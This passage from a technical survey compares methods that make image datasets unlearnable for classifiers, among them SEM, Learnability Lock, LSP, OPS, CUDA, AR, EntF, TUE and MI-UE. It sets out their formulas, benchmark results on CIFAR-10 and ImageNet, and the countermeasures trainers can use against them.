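| Noise only | 15 hours | 88.28 |
| Surrogate only | 6 hours | 37.90 |
| Surrogate only, with random changes for the noise (SEM) | 6 hours | 30.26 |

REM takes nearly a day to run, and most of that time goes into a step that weakens the protection. REM's robustness comes from the adversarially trained surrogate. When Liu and colleagues left the worst-case changes out of both the noise and surrogate updates, accuracy was about 89%, similar to training on images without noise.

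They also saved the surrogate and the noise at different stages of REM's training and measured how well each withstood worst-case changes. The strength of the protection correlated with the surrogate's robustness at 0.95 and with the noise's robustness at −0.58. These figures are consistent with the ablation but are weaker evidence, since many things change together during training.

Their own method, stable error-minimising noise or SEM, keeps the adversarial training of the surrogate. In the noise update, it replaces the worst-case *r* with a random one, drawn uniformly between −ρ and ρ:

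$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(f(t(x+\delta)+r_{\text{random}};\theta),\,y)$$

The protector again uses signed steps and clips them, but saves time because each step no longer needs a search for *r*. Liu and colleagues think that random changes also work better because worst-case changes are too similar to one another, so the noise fits a narrow range of them and fails outside it. A two-dimensional plot of the perturbations is consistent with this hypothesis but does not confirm it.

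The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255. The REM and SEM noise was made to withstand adversarial training with a radius of 4/255.

| Trainer's radius ρ | Clean pictures (%) | EM (%) | TAP (%) | REM (%) | SEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 | 10.52 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 28.21 | 12.16 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 | 21.68 |
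| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 35.80 | 23.43 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 | 31.92 |

TAP fails at the smallest radius, while EM still works at 1/255 but quickly loses its effect at larger radii. SEM outperforms REM in every row, including the one for ordinary training.

SEM still requires a guess about the trainer's radius. A wrong guess can weaken the protection by more than the slight loss Liu and colleagues describe. Against a trainer at 4/255, noise made for 3/255 allowed 62.09% accuracy, almost twice as much as noise made for the correct radius. But noise made for 2/255 allowed only 35.63%, so accuracy does not rise steadily as the guess gets further from the correct radius.

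The variant that uses worst-case changes only to train the surrogate chooses δ by lowering the task loss, as EM does, apart from the random crops and flips. Both are input-guided, but the variant withstands adversarial training fairly well and EM hardly at all. This difference comes from how the protector trained the surrogate, which the classification does not consider. ARMOR and AUE, two later methods whose class is disputed, also change how the surrogate is trained.

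### Learnability Lock: noise that the owner can undo

EM, TAP, REM and SEM spoil the data for everyone who has only the released copy. Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, let the protector give authorised users a key that restores the pictures. They keep EM's alternating minimisation but replace the free perturbation δ with an invertible function *g*, one for each class, whose parameters ψ are the key:

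$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\psi}\mathcal{L}(f(g_{\psi}^{(y)}(x);\theta),\,y)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|g_{\psi}^{(y)}(x)-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The method remains input-guided, because only the task loss determines ψ, and ψ belongs to the alteration and not to the surrogate.

The linear version multiplies each pixel value by a number *w* and adds a number *b*. Each pixel value has its own *w* and *b*, which all pictures of the class share. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *w* stays within ε/2 of 1 and *b* within ε/2 of 0. Each can therefore change a pixel value by at most ε/2, which keeps the total change within the budget ε. To unlock a picture, the user subtracts *b* and divides by *w*. The key for CIFAR-10 consists of 61,440 numbers, two for each of the 3,072 pixel values in each of the ten classes.

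With *w* = 1.01 and *b* = −0.004, for example, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.602 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.905. Because the change varies between pictures, a trainer cannot subtract a single shared pattern, as they could with class-wise EM. Peng and Chen therefore expect the lock to be hard to reverse-engineer. But the linear lock is much weaker than a secure cipher, because two leaked originals give two equations for *w* and *b* at each pixel, which is enough to solve for both if the two pixel values differ. Rounding to whole colour levels would make the solution less exact, and a trainer might need several originals.

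The second version uses a small convolutional network *h* to compute the change from the picture itself:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\tanh(h_{\psi}^{(y)}(x))$$

Peng and Chen restrict *h* so that a change in its input never produces a larger change in its output. This makes the perturbation invertible. To recover the original picture, the user starts with the released picture as a first guess, computes the change *h* would make to that guess, subtracts that change from the released picture, and repeats with the result until the guess settles. The recovered picture has only a very small error. The key can also be much smaller than for the linear lock, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture.

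On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the linear lock reduced accuracy from 91.60% to 12.38%, and unlocking brought it back to 90.66%. The convolutional lock reduced accuracy from 91.02% to 16.60%, and unlocking raised it to 91.95%. When Peng and Chen tried to unlock the data with a key made for another lock, accuracy stayed below 20%.

The locks also withstood adversarial training somewhat better than additive noise did. With ResNet-50 and a radius of 8/255, accuracy reached 65.53% for the linear lock and 71.78% for the convolutional one, compared with 85.89% for EM and 86.09% for error-maximising noise. But a model that is right two times out of three may still be useful to an unauthorised trainer. Among augmentations, Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, raised accuracy the most, to 43.88% for the linear lock and 36.97% for the convolutional one.

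### Gains and costs

These methods are attractive mainly because they are simple. A protector who can train an image classifier already has the loss and the gradients, and needs no theory of how the trainer's weights will develop. The methods also need little computation because they have no inner maximisation. Huang and colleagues report that EM on CIFAR-10 takes about 10% of the time of a normal training run with class-wise noise, and 60% with sample-wise noise. TAP took half an hour in the tests of *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, although the protector must first train a surrogate on clean data. Fowl and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, since not every protector has enough clean data.

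All of the methods need labels to compute the task loss. Learnability Lock also needs them to reverse the perturbation, because the user has to know an image's class to choose the right inverse function.

The surrogate adds further uncertainty. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that error-minimising and error-maximising noise both depend on one, and that good results on similar networks do not guarantee good results on others. The robust methods REM and SEM show this most clearly. Under adversarial training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, REM noise made with ResNet-18 limited the larger ResNet-50 to 40.65% accuracy, but DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, close to its 83.27% on clean images. SEM lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy only to 77.85%. On CIFAR-100, SEM gave almost no protection against VGG-16, which reached 57.11% with the noise and 57.14% without it.

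Running time becomes a problem with larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with four GPUs, EM took 3.9 hours, TAP 5.2 and REM 51.2. Li and colleagues list the computation needed to generate perturbations among the field's open problems. Some methods avoid most of this computation by adding patterns to the images without using a deep surrogate.

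## Input patterns made without a deep surrogate

A protector can also write a label-linked pattern into each picture without a deep network. Li and colleagues count such methods as direct input perturbation, but their general formula minimises a loss and fits several of these methods only loosely. LSP, AR and CUDA turn random numbers into patterns without minimising anything. OPS searches for its pattern but scores candidates by simple statistics of the pictures rather than by a network's loss.

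### LSP: patches that a linear model can classify

A linear model gives each class a score by multiplying every input number by a weight and adding the results. Perturbations are linearly separable by class if some set of weights gives each one its highest score for its own class. Yu and colleagues found this property, exactly or nearly, in all five sets of perturbations they examined. Suspecting that it came from the surrogates' usual ReLU activation, which makes a network piecewise linear, they remade three of the sets using a smoothly curved activation. Linear models still classified between 92.7% and 100% of the perturbations correctly.

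Separability could still have been a by-product of something else that did the damage. To test this, they built linearly separable perturbations (LSP) from random numbers alone. For CIFAR-10, the recipe is:

1. The protector assigns each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
2. For each picture, it draws a random point near the corner of the picture's class.
3. It turns each of the point's 25 numbers into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, lays the patches out in a grid and crops the grid to the size of the picture.
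4. It scales the pattern down and adds it to the picture.

The scaling limits the root-mean-square change to 6 colour levels, but individual pixels can change by more. The patches are essential because ordinary crops and flips restored high accuracy when each pixel had its own random number.

LSP reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 13.54%, while EM reduced it to 19.93% in the same experiment. Generating LSP's patterns took under three seconds on one CPU core and required no images, while EM took about an hour on a GPU. In the face-recognition test also used for EM, LSP held accuracy on the 50 protected people to 13.6%, slightly lower than EM did.

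### OPS: one altered pixel per class

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduces the pattern to a single pixel. For each class, the protector tries every position in the 32 by 32 grid with eight colours, in which each channel is either 0 or 255, for a total of 8,192 candidates. The protector scores each candidate by the average difference between its colour and the original pixel, divided by the variance of that difference across the class. This favours candidates that change the pixel strongly and by a similar amount in all pictures of the class. The protector then applies the highest-scoring candidate to every picture in the class.

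ResNet-18 then reached 15.56% accuracy on clean images, and DenseNet-121 reached 11.45%. Wu and colleagues checked that the networks relied on the pixel by moving the perturbations onto other, randomly chosen images. The network trained on OPS data predicted the label associated with the perturbation 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for EM and chance level for a network trained on clean data. A ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 also generalised badly after fine-tuning on OPS images.

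OPS exceeds the usual perturbation budget because it can change one pixel in each image by up to 255 levels. The small worst-case changes used in adversarial training cannot undo a change that large. When Wu and colleagues combined OPS with EM, adversarially trained models reached only 10.61% accuracy, compared with 83.02% for EM alone.

### CUDA: a different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the pictures of each class with a separate filter. The protector sets one randomly chosen entry of a small square filter to 1 and draws the others at random between 0 and a blur parameter, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10. The protector then applies the filter to every picture in the class and divides each result by its largest value to keep the colours in range. The random seed is a private key. Anyone with an original picture could work out the filter, so the method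 assumes the protector deletes the originals.

The blur changes each picture differently, most strongly along edges, so there is no fixed pattern to subtract. On blurred CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 18.48% accuracy with ordinary training and 44.4% with adversarial training. On 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 8.96% and 40.08%, compared with 80.66% for ordinary training on clean data. Blurring CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds. Sadasivan and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that in a simplified model with two Gaussian clusters, suitable blurs make the best classifier for the blurred data less accurate on the clean data.

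CUDA's blur is much easier to see than the other perturbations. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that it changes each pixel by an average of about 22 colour levels on CIFAR-10. In the same paper, clipping the change to the usual 8 levels raised accuracy from 24.74% to 87.45%, close to the 91.45% for clean images. CUDA's resistance to adversarial training therefore comes at least partly from its larger pixel changes.

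### AR: each pixel computed from its neighbours

Autoregressive noise (AR) follows a rule in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. A one-dimensional example with invented numbers is

$$z_t = 0.6\,z_{t-1} + 0.4\,z_{t-2}$$

Starting from 1 and −1, the rule gives −0.2 and then −0.52. The filter (0.4, 0.6, −1) detects this rule because it gives zero on any three neighbouring values. For 1, −1 and −0.2, the result is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0. It is still zero if the starting values change or the noise is scaled.

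*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* generates noise for images with a sliding window of 3 by 3 pixels. The protector fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then slides the window across the grid and computes each new value as a weighted sum of the other eight in the window. Each class has its own weights for each colour channel. The protector then discards the random border and scales the result. Because the starting numbers differ, every image gets different noise, but all the noise in a class follows the same rule. Convolutional networks consist of small sliding filters, so they are well suited to detecting such a rule. A three-layer network with hand-set weights can classify the noise perfectly.

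The same ten sets of weights reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, 6.77% on the house-number dataset SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger images. A vision transformer, which is not built from sliding filters, reached 19.66% on CIFAR-10, its lowest accuracy under any of the six kinds of noise compared. Halving the size of the noise raised ResNet-18's accuracy only to 14.28%.

### A counterexample to separability

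*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by AR's designers, tested the idea that unlearnable data works because its perturbations are linearly separable. It fitted linear models to the perturbations from a group of methods that included AR, REM and OPS. For almost every method, the perturbations were perfectly or nearly perfectly separable, but the linear model fitted only 39.58% of AR's perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images.

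Linear separability is therefore not necessary for protection, though LSP had shown that it can be sufficient. The methods may all use patterns that are simple for the trainer's network to learn. For a convolutional network, these include rules that a linear model cannot learn.

This also weakens an argument for CUDA. Sadasivan and colleagues say that its changes are not linearly separable, based on a t-SNE plot, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. But data can look mixed in such a plot and still be linearly separable, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out about a similar case.

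### What networks still learn

A network with low clean test accuracy may still have learned useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images and saved its weights after each epoch. They then retrained only the final layer of each saved network on 5,000 clean images. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy this way, so a higher figure indicates that training had produced useful features.

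The best saved network reached 69.99% for TAP, 58.73% for AR, 47.70% for OPS and 43.31% for LSP. With TAP, the network's features kept improving throughout training, which fits the explanation that TAP's noise contains real class features under the wrong labels. With AR, the network learned useful features in the first few passes, but they then deteriorated. Class-wise EM left the network slightly worse than one with random weights, at 34.09%. A vision transformer trained on any of the protected datasets scored at least seven points higher than the same model with random weights.

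Retraining the last layer is more useful as a diagnosis than as a way around the protection. A trainer with 5,000 clean pictures could train on those alone, which gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 81.01% in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* and 68.78% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. But the experiment undermines the promise of privacy, because a model with low accuracy may still have learned something from the protected pictures.

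### Removing patterns by projection

If a linear model can find the pattern, a trainer can use one to remove it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fit a linear model to the protected pictures, without needing any originals. For CIFAR-10 this gives ten lists of 3,072 weights, one per class, which form the matrix *W*. They rewrite these lists as ten perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of *Q*, and remove from each picture *x* whatever lies along them:

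$$W = QR,\qquad x_{\text{recovered}} = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

For OPS, the weights concentrate on the altered pixels, so the projection removes little else. The trainer then fits a normal network to the recovered images. The next table gives clean test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255.

| Perturbation | No countermeasure (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Projection (%) |
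|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 86.18 | 87.99 |
| OPS | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| EM, class-wise | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| EM, sample-wise | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| AR | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |
| TAP | 7.96 | 85.32 | 14.74 |
| REM | 26.86 | 87.07 | 25.83 |

Projection nearly eliminates the effect of LSP, OPS and class-wise EM, and takes far less compute than adversarial training, which fails against OPS. It does nothing against AR and very little against TAP. TAP's perturbations are linearly separable on their own, but the linear model has to learn them from the perturbed images, which is harder when they vary from one image to the next.

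Projection removes one direction per class, so it becomes destructive when there are many classes and few pixels. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it reduced accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%.

### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

If simple patterns are enough, the protector may not need a deep surrogate to optimise them either. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, published in 2026, the surrogate is a linear model that computes class scores directly from the pixels. The protector first trains it on clean pictures, then freezes it and solves

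$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,u\big)$$

It subtracts the perturbation rather than adding it, so the released picture is x − δ. The cross-entropy term CE makes the perturbation alone recognisable as the picture's class. The KL term measures how far the prediction for the released picture is from the uniform distribution *u*.

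These aims are compatible because subtracting one image from another also subtracts their scores under a linear model. Suppose a frog picture and δ both score 2 for "frog" and 0 for every other class. The released picture, which is the original minus δ, then scores 0 for every class, so the linear model can no longer classify it as a frog. But a new network can learn that the subtracted pattern always comes with the label "frog".

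The protector takes 30 signed steps per picture, with λ = 0.9 and the usual budget of 8/255. Five networks reached between about 13% and 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and below 4% on 100 ImageNet classes. Making the CIFAR-10 perturbations took 40.5 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for EM and 15 hours for REM.

Nearly all the protection comes from the cross-entropy term. With ordinary crops and flips, accuracy was 90.71% when the protector used only the KL term and 13.12% when it used only cross-entropy. Using both mainly made the protection steadier under other augmentations. The KL term depends only on class scores, and a linear model has no hidden features, so the method counts as input-guided even though the KL term is not strictly a task loss.

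*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also proposes that unlearnable data works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. It measures this by the drop in accuracy after one small adversarial step on the test images, which works well against nearly linear models. With half the training data protected, all eight methods increased the drop. This is indirect evidence, because a network that relies on faint patterns could also be vulnerable to such a step without being linear. At the smallest step size, AR caused one of the largest increases, even though a linear model cannot separate its perturbations.

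### Bayes-error optimisation

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to make the labels harder to predict, whereas the methods above give the trainer a pattern that makes them easier to predict. They do this by raising the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show frogs and 30% show toads, even the best possible classifier is wrong on 30% of them.

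The protector cannot calculate this quantity exactly, so it estimates class probabilities from nearby pictures. With x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ for an altered picture and *s* for the similarity of two pictures, the estimate and the objective are

$$\hat p(c\mid x'_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i:\,y_j=c}s(x'_j,x'_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}s(x'_j,x'_i)}$$

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ 1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_c\,\hat p(c\mid x'_i)$$

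If a picture's frog neighbours have a total similarity to it of 0.8 and its toad neighbours have a total of 0.2, the picture contributes 0.2 to the estimated error. Changing the picture until both totals are 0.5 raises this to 0.5. The protector does this for all pictures by gradient ascent and clips each change to the budget.

Zhang and colleagues use no network for points on a plane, but for photographs they measure similarity between ResNet-18 features. The objective for photographs consists of distances among these internal features, with no task loss, so this version counts as latent-guided under the deletion test.

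Zhang and colleagues state that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error never ends up below its starting value. A corollary extends this to datasets where some images must stay unchanged. Their proof has a gap because it requires the gradient to change smoothly but only limits the gradient's size. The maximum over classes makes the gradient jump whenever two classes tie.

Even with a complete proof, we would know little about clean test accuracy. The guarantee allows the estimated Bayes error to stay the same, and it applies to the altered pictures, while the protector cares about accuracy on clean ones. These can differ greatly. EM's altered pictures are very easy to classify, yet a network trained on them does poorly on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.057 to 0.245, at which the best classifier would still label about 75% of the altered pictures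 correctly. ResNet-18 reached only 28.12% on clean pictures, so something other than the higher Bayes error must explain much of the loss.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses gradients to explain why protected images usually do not stop a network from learning from clean images in the same training set. If the average weight gradients of the protected and clean images are at right angles, a small update from the protected images leaves the loss on the clean ones unchanged. For eight methods, the measured gradients were nearly at right angles after ten passes through the data, though not at the start. With half the CIFAR-10 images protected, accuracy was between 88% and 91% for all eight methods.

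Unlike EM, Bayes-error optimisation lowered accuracy even when half the training set was clean. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the protected half reduced this to 69.68%, while adding EM pictures instead raised it to 92.51%. If other researchers can reproduce this result, it would be the method's main advantage, since a protector rarely controls the whole training set. Adding AR pictures also lowered accuracy, but mainly when clean pictures were scarce. With 5% clean data, accuracy fell from 74.97% to 62.69%.

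Adversarial training on fully protected data raised accuracy from 28.12% to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with ordinary training on clean pictures, which gives about 95%, and conclude that the model is largely unusable. A fairer baseline is adversarial training on clean pictures, which at a radius of 8/255 gave 84.79% in the SEM experiments and 80.59% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. By that comparison, the perturbations account for roughly six to ten of the 20 or so points lost.

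### Speed and regular patterns

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* includes a comparison of several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. PIL stands for the paper's own method:

| Method | Time to make (s) | Crops and flips (%) | With greyscale (%) | JPEG at quality 50 (%) | Adversarial training at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | – | 91.45 | 88.84 | 87.87 | 80.59 |
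| EM | 1,650 | 24.82 | 89.15 | 55.12 | 80.21 |
| LSP | 2.5 | 23.92 | 82.79 | 34.72 | 79.79 |
| AR | 15,230 | 17.57 | 38.38 | 86.53 | 71.72 |
| PIL | 40.5 | 12.87 | 17.01 | 50.87 | 79.25 |

LSP and PIL are far faster than EM. AR needs neither a surrogate nor a GPU but took more than four hours, so working without a network doesn't guarantee speed. The more dependable advantage is that these patterns are not fitted to one deep architecture, and those from AR and LSP don't depend on the dataset either.

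The patterns' regularity makes them easy to learn, but also easy to remove once a trainer knows what to look for. Converting the images to greyscale defeats LSP, which suggests that much of its signal is in the colours. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, almost completely removes AR, but LSP's large patches survive it better. PIL withstands greyscale but loses much of its effect under JPEG. Both PIL and LSP offer almost no protection against adversarial training at this radius.

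## Latent guidance: steering by internal features

In latent guidance, the protector picks a target in a network's feature space and changes the picture until its features reach it. The version of Bayes-error optimisation for photographs works this way, using distances between ResNet-18 features. Other methods differ mainly in the target. Some mix the features of different classes together, while others pull each class's features into a tight group, and both can ruin training.

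### From a feature distance to a pixel change

In the small network from the first section, the feature extractor φ turns the 3,072 numbers of a picture into 64 features. Suppose the protector wants these features to approach a point *c*, such as the average feature vector of another class. The squared distance and its gradient with respect to the pixels are

$$D(\delta)=\|\varphi(x+\delta)-c\|^2,\qquad \nabla_{\delta}D=2\,J^{\top}\big(\varphi(x+\delta)-c\big)$$

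The difference φ(x + δ) − c lists how far each feature is from its target. The matrix *J* has 64 rows and 3,072 columns, and each entry is the rate at which one feature changes with one pixel value. Multiplying the two turns 64 feature errors into 3,072 pixel slopes. In the earlier two-pixel example, *J* has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the difference is (1, −1), which gives the same slopes of +2 and −4.

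Backpropagation computes the product without writing out all 196,608 entries of *J*. The protector then takes a signed step, clips it to the budget and computes the gradient again, because *J* changes with the picture.

The extractor also limits what the protector can achieve. If small pixel changes barely move the features, the protector will use up the budget long before the picture's features reach *c*. Adversarial training produces such extractors because it teaches a network to ignore small changes. Ordinary training leaves many directions in which a faint pattern moves the features a long way.

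### Entangling and compacting

Entangling spreads each class out until it overlaps with others. Compacting draws the pictures of a class together and keeps the classes apart. As mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues describe latent guidance as entangling, but their general objective minimises the distance within classes divided by the distance between them. A small example with invented numbers shows what this does. Two frogs and two toads each have a single feature, and the protector considers two ways of changing it:

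| Arrangement | Frogs | Toads | Distance within a class | Distance between class centres | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 2 | 6 and 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Compacted | 0.5 and 1.5 | 6.5 and 7.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Entangled | 0 and 5 | 3 and 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

Minimising the ratio produces the compacted arrangement, so a protector who wants to entangle the classes would have to maximise it instead. The survey's description fits EntF, but its formula fits MI-UE, so a single formula with a fixed sign cannot cover the whole class of methods.

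Entangling could hurt a trainer because overlapping classes are hard to tell apart. Compacting does harm if the noise is what holds each class together, because a new network then learns the noise as a shortcut and can't reliably place clean pictures of frogs. Grouping by itself seems helpful, since a good classifier trained on clean pictures also places frogs near frogs and toads near toads.

### EntF: making classes overlap

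Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, aimed their method at trainers who use adversarial training with a radius at least as large as the protector's budget. Most researchers considered such trainers nearly immune. The method, EntF, is short for entangled features and comes in two versions:

$$\text{push:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|\qquad\qquad \text{pull:}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|$$

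Here μ_y is the average feature vector of the picture's own class, and μ_y′ is that of another class. For a picture of a frog, the push version moves its features away from the frog average in whatever direction is easiest, while the pull version moves them toward the average of the other class.

The protector first trains a reference network adversarially, for instance at a radius of 4/255, computes the class centres from its features, and then perturbs each picture within the usual 8/255. Adversarial training matters here because it makes a network rely on features that survive small changes, and the protector needs to disturb these features. They move only a little within the budget, which probably leaves many pictures between two classes.

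On CIFAR-10, with both the budget and the trainer's radius at 8/255, EntF lowered clean test accuracy by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the effect of earlier methods, which would have lowered accuracy by about two points. They also compare the drop to the effect of discarding 83% of the training data.

This result is consistent with the inequality from *Stable Unlearnable Example*, because EntF can reduce accuracy by making a low training loss hard to reach. But a 13-point drop from about 85% still leaves the trainer with a model that is about 72% accurate.

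Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) later re-tested EntF in the same setting and measured a smaller drop of 9.4 points. Their paper, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, describes EntF as ineffective against adversarial training at smaller radii, but its own results show losses of 9 to 12 points at every radius from 2/255 to 8/255. EntF does fail against ordinary training, which reaches 91.96% accuracy on EntF data compared with 94.45% on clean images. A network without adversarial training can use faint features that the robust reference network ignores, and EntF does not target those features. Wen and colleagues suggest combining EntF with a second kind of noise to counter both kinds of training.

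### TUE: two terms in two different spaces

A trainer can also start training without labels. In contrastive learning, the trainer makes two augmented versions of each picture and trains a network to give both similar features. Many variants also push the features of different pictures apart. The trainer then freezes the network and fits a single layer on top with labels. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that error-minimising noise has almost no effect on this procedure. With SimCLR, a common form of contrastive learning, ResNet-18 reached 89.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the noise and 90.04% without it.

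Their method, TUE, alternates between training a surrogate on the altered pictures and updating the noise, as EM does, but with a different objective for the noise:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(\varphi(T_1(x_i+\delta_i)),\,\varphi(T_2(x_i+\delta_i))\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSD}}(\{\delta_i,y_i\})$$

The first term is the contrastive loss for two random augmentations, T₁ and T₂. Making it small gives the trainer's network an easy way to match the two versions of a picture, by recognising the noise. The second term is the class-wise separability discriminant, or CSD. For two classes *a* and *b*, it uses the ratio

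$$\frac{\sigma_a+\sigma_b}{\|c_a-c_b\|}$$

where *c* is the average perturbation of a class and σ is the average distance of the class's perturbations from it. This looks like the survey's ratio of distances, but it contains neither the picture *x* nor the extractor φ. Each perturbation enters as a list of pixel changes, so CSD compacts the classes in the input space, not in the feature space.

The separate tests of the two terms show how they divide the work. The table gives clean test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

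| What guides the noise | Ordinary training with labels (%) | SimCLR, then one layer with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean pictures) | 93.79 | 90.04 |
| Contrastive loss only | 92.86 | 47.78 |
| CSD only | 9.99 | 80.33 |
| Both (TUE) | 10.67 | 52.38 |

The feature-based term gives almost no protection against ordinary training with labels, and the pixel-based term gives little against SimCLR. Ren and colleagues attribute the first failure to the contrastive loss, which doesn't use labels. The noise it produces varies from picture to picture and has no pattern for each class, so a network that trains with labels gains nothing from it.

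TUE is a hybrid under the deletion test, so it is a poor example of pure latent guidance. Its contrastive term compares internal features, while its CSD term describes a pattern in the input and needs no network. The contrastive term counts as latent guidance here, although it could also be seen as the surrogate's own task loss, because the methods in this report aim to spoil classification, and for that task the contrastive loss only arranges features.

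TUE's noise also works on images it wasn't made for. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the perturbations among images of the same class, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% with EM but stayed near 10% with SimCLR-based TUE. When they applied noise made on CIFAR-10 to the house numbers of SVHN, accuracy was 24.72% with EM and between 11.72% and 13.95% with the three versions of TUE.

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so there they created new patterns by mixing two existing ones:

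$$\delta'=\alpha\,\delta_a+(1-\alpha)\,\delta_b$$

The mixture is used as a perturbation for a new class if *a* and *b* come from different classes, and as an extra perturbation for their class if they come from the same one. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 5.10% and 10.53% for TUE and 21.80% for EM.

This flexibility probably comes from the input-space term. LSP, which uses no network, transferred just as well, with accuracies of 7.77% on SVHN and 9.35% on CIFAR-100. When Ren and colleagues combined EM with the SimCLR loss and left out CSD, accuracy on SVHN rose to 79.25%. It was only 11.14% when they replaced SimCLR with SimSiam, another contrastive method, so noise can sometimes transfer without CSD, but not dependably.

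The main tests of the protection against contrastive learning all used a favourable case, in which the trainer and the protector used the same contrastive algorithm. The protection also works only if the protector alters most of the data. When only one CIFAR-10 class was altered, models trained the ordinary way recognised at most 0.2% of that class's clean test pictures, but models trained with contrastive learning still recognised 82.7% to 94.4%.

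### MI-UE: compacting the features themselves

Ren and colleagues also tried a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It worked as well as TUE against ordinary training, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.12%, so compacting can also work in feature space. Zhu and colleagues built their method, MI-UE, on a similar loss. They use mutual information (the "MI" in the name) to explain why unlearnable data works.

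Let *uᵢ* be the feature vector of the *i*-th altered picture, scaled to length one. The product uᵢ·uₖ is then the cosine similarity of two pictures, which is 1 when their features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each picture in a batch, the main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}\right)$$

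The temperature τ determines how strongly the most similar pictures dominate the sums. Suppose τ = 1 and a frog picture shares its batch with one other frog and one toad. If its similarity to each is 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the protector raises the similarity to the other frog to 0.9 and lowers the similarity to the toad to −0.1, the fraction falls to 0.37 and the loss to 0.31.

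The surrogate, a ResNet-18, meanwhile trains on the altered pictures with cross-entropy. In each of 100 rounds, the protector updates the noise with ten signed steps of 0.2/255. The objective for δ does not include cross-entropy, so the method is latent-guided, although it needs labels to group the pictures.

A second term with weight ζ penalises the plain distance between features, and it contributes very little. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.95% with both terms, 10.09% without the distance term and 51.65% without the similarity term. Increasing ζ from its default of 0.1 to 10 raised accuracy to 45.90%. As printed, the formula for the distance term covers the entire batch, so it also pulls different classes together, which may be why a large ζ weakens the protection so much.

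MI-UE reduced accuracy to about chance on all three datasets tested (9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on 100 ImageNet classes). Halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 10.49%. In separate experiments, the error-maximising noise of Fowl and colleagues lost much of its effect at that budget.

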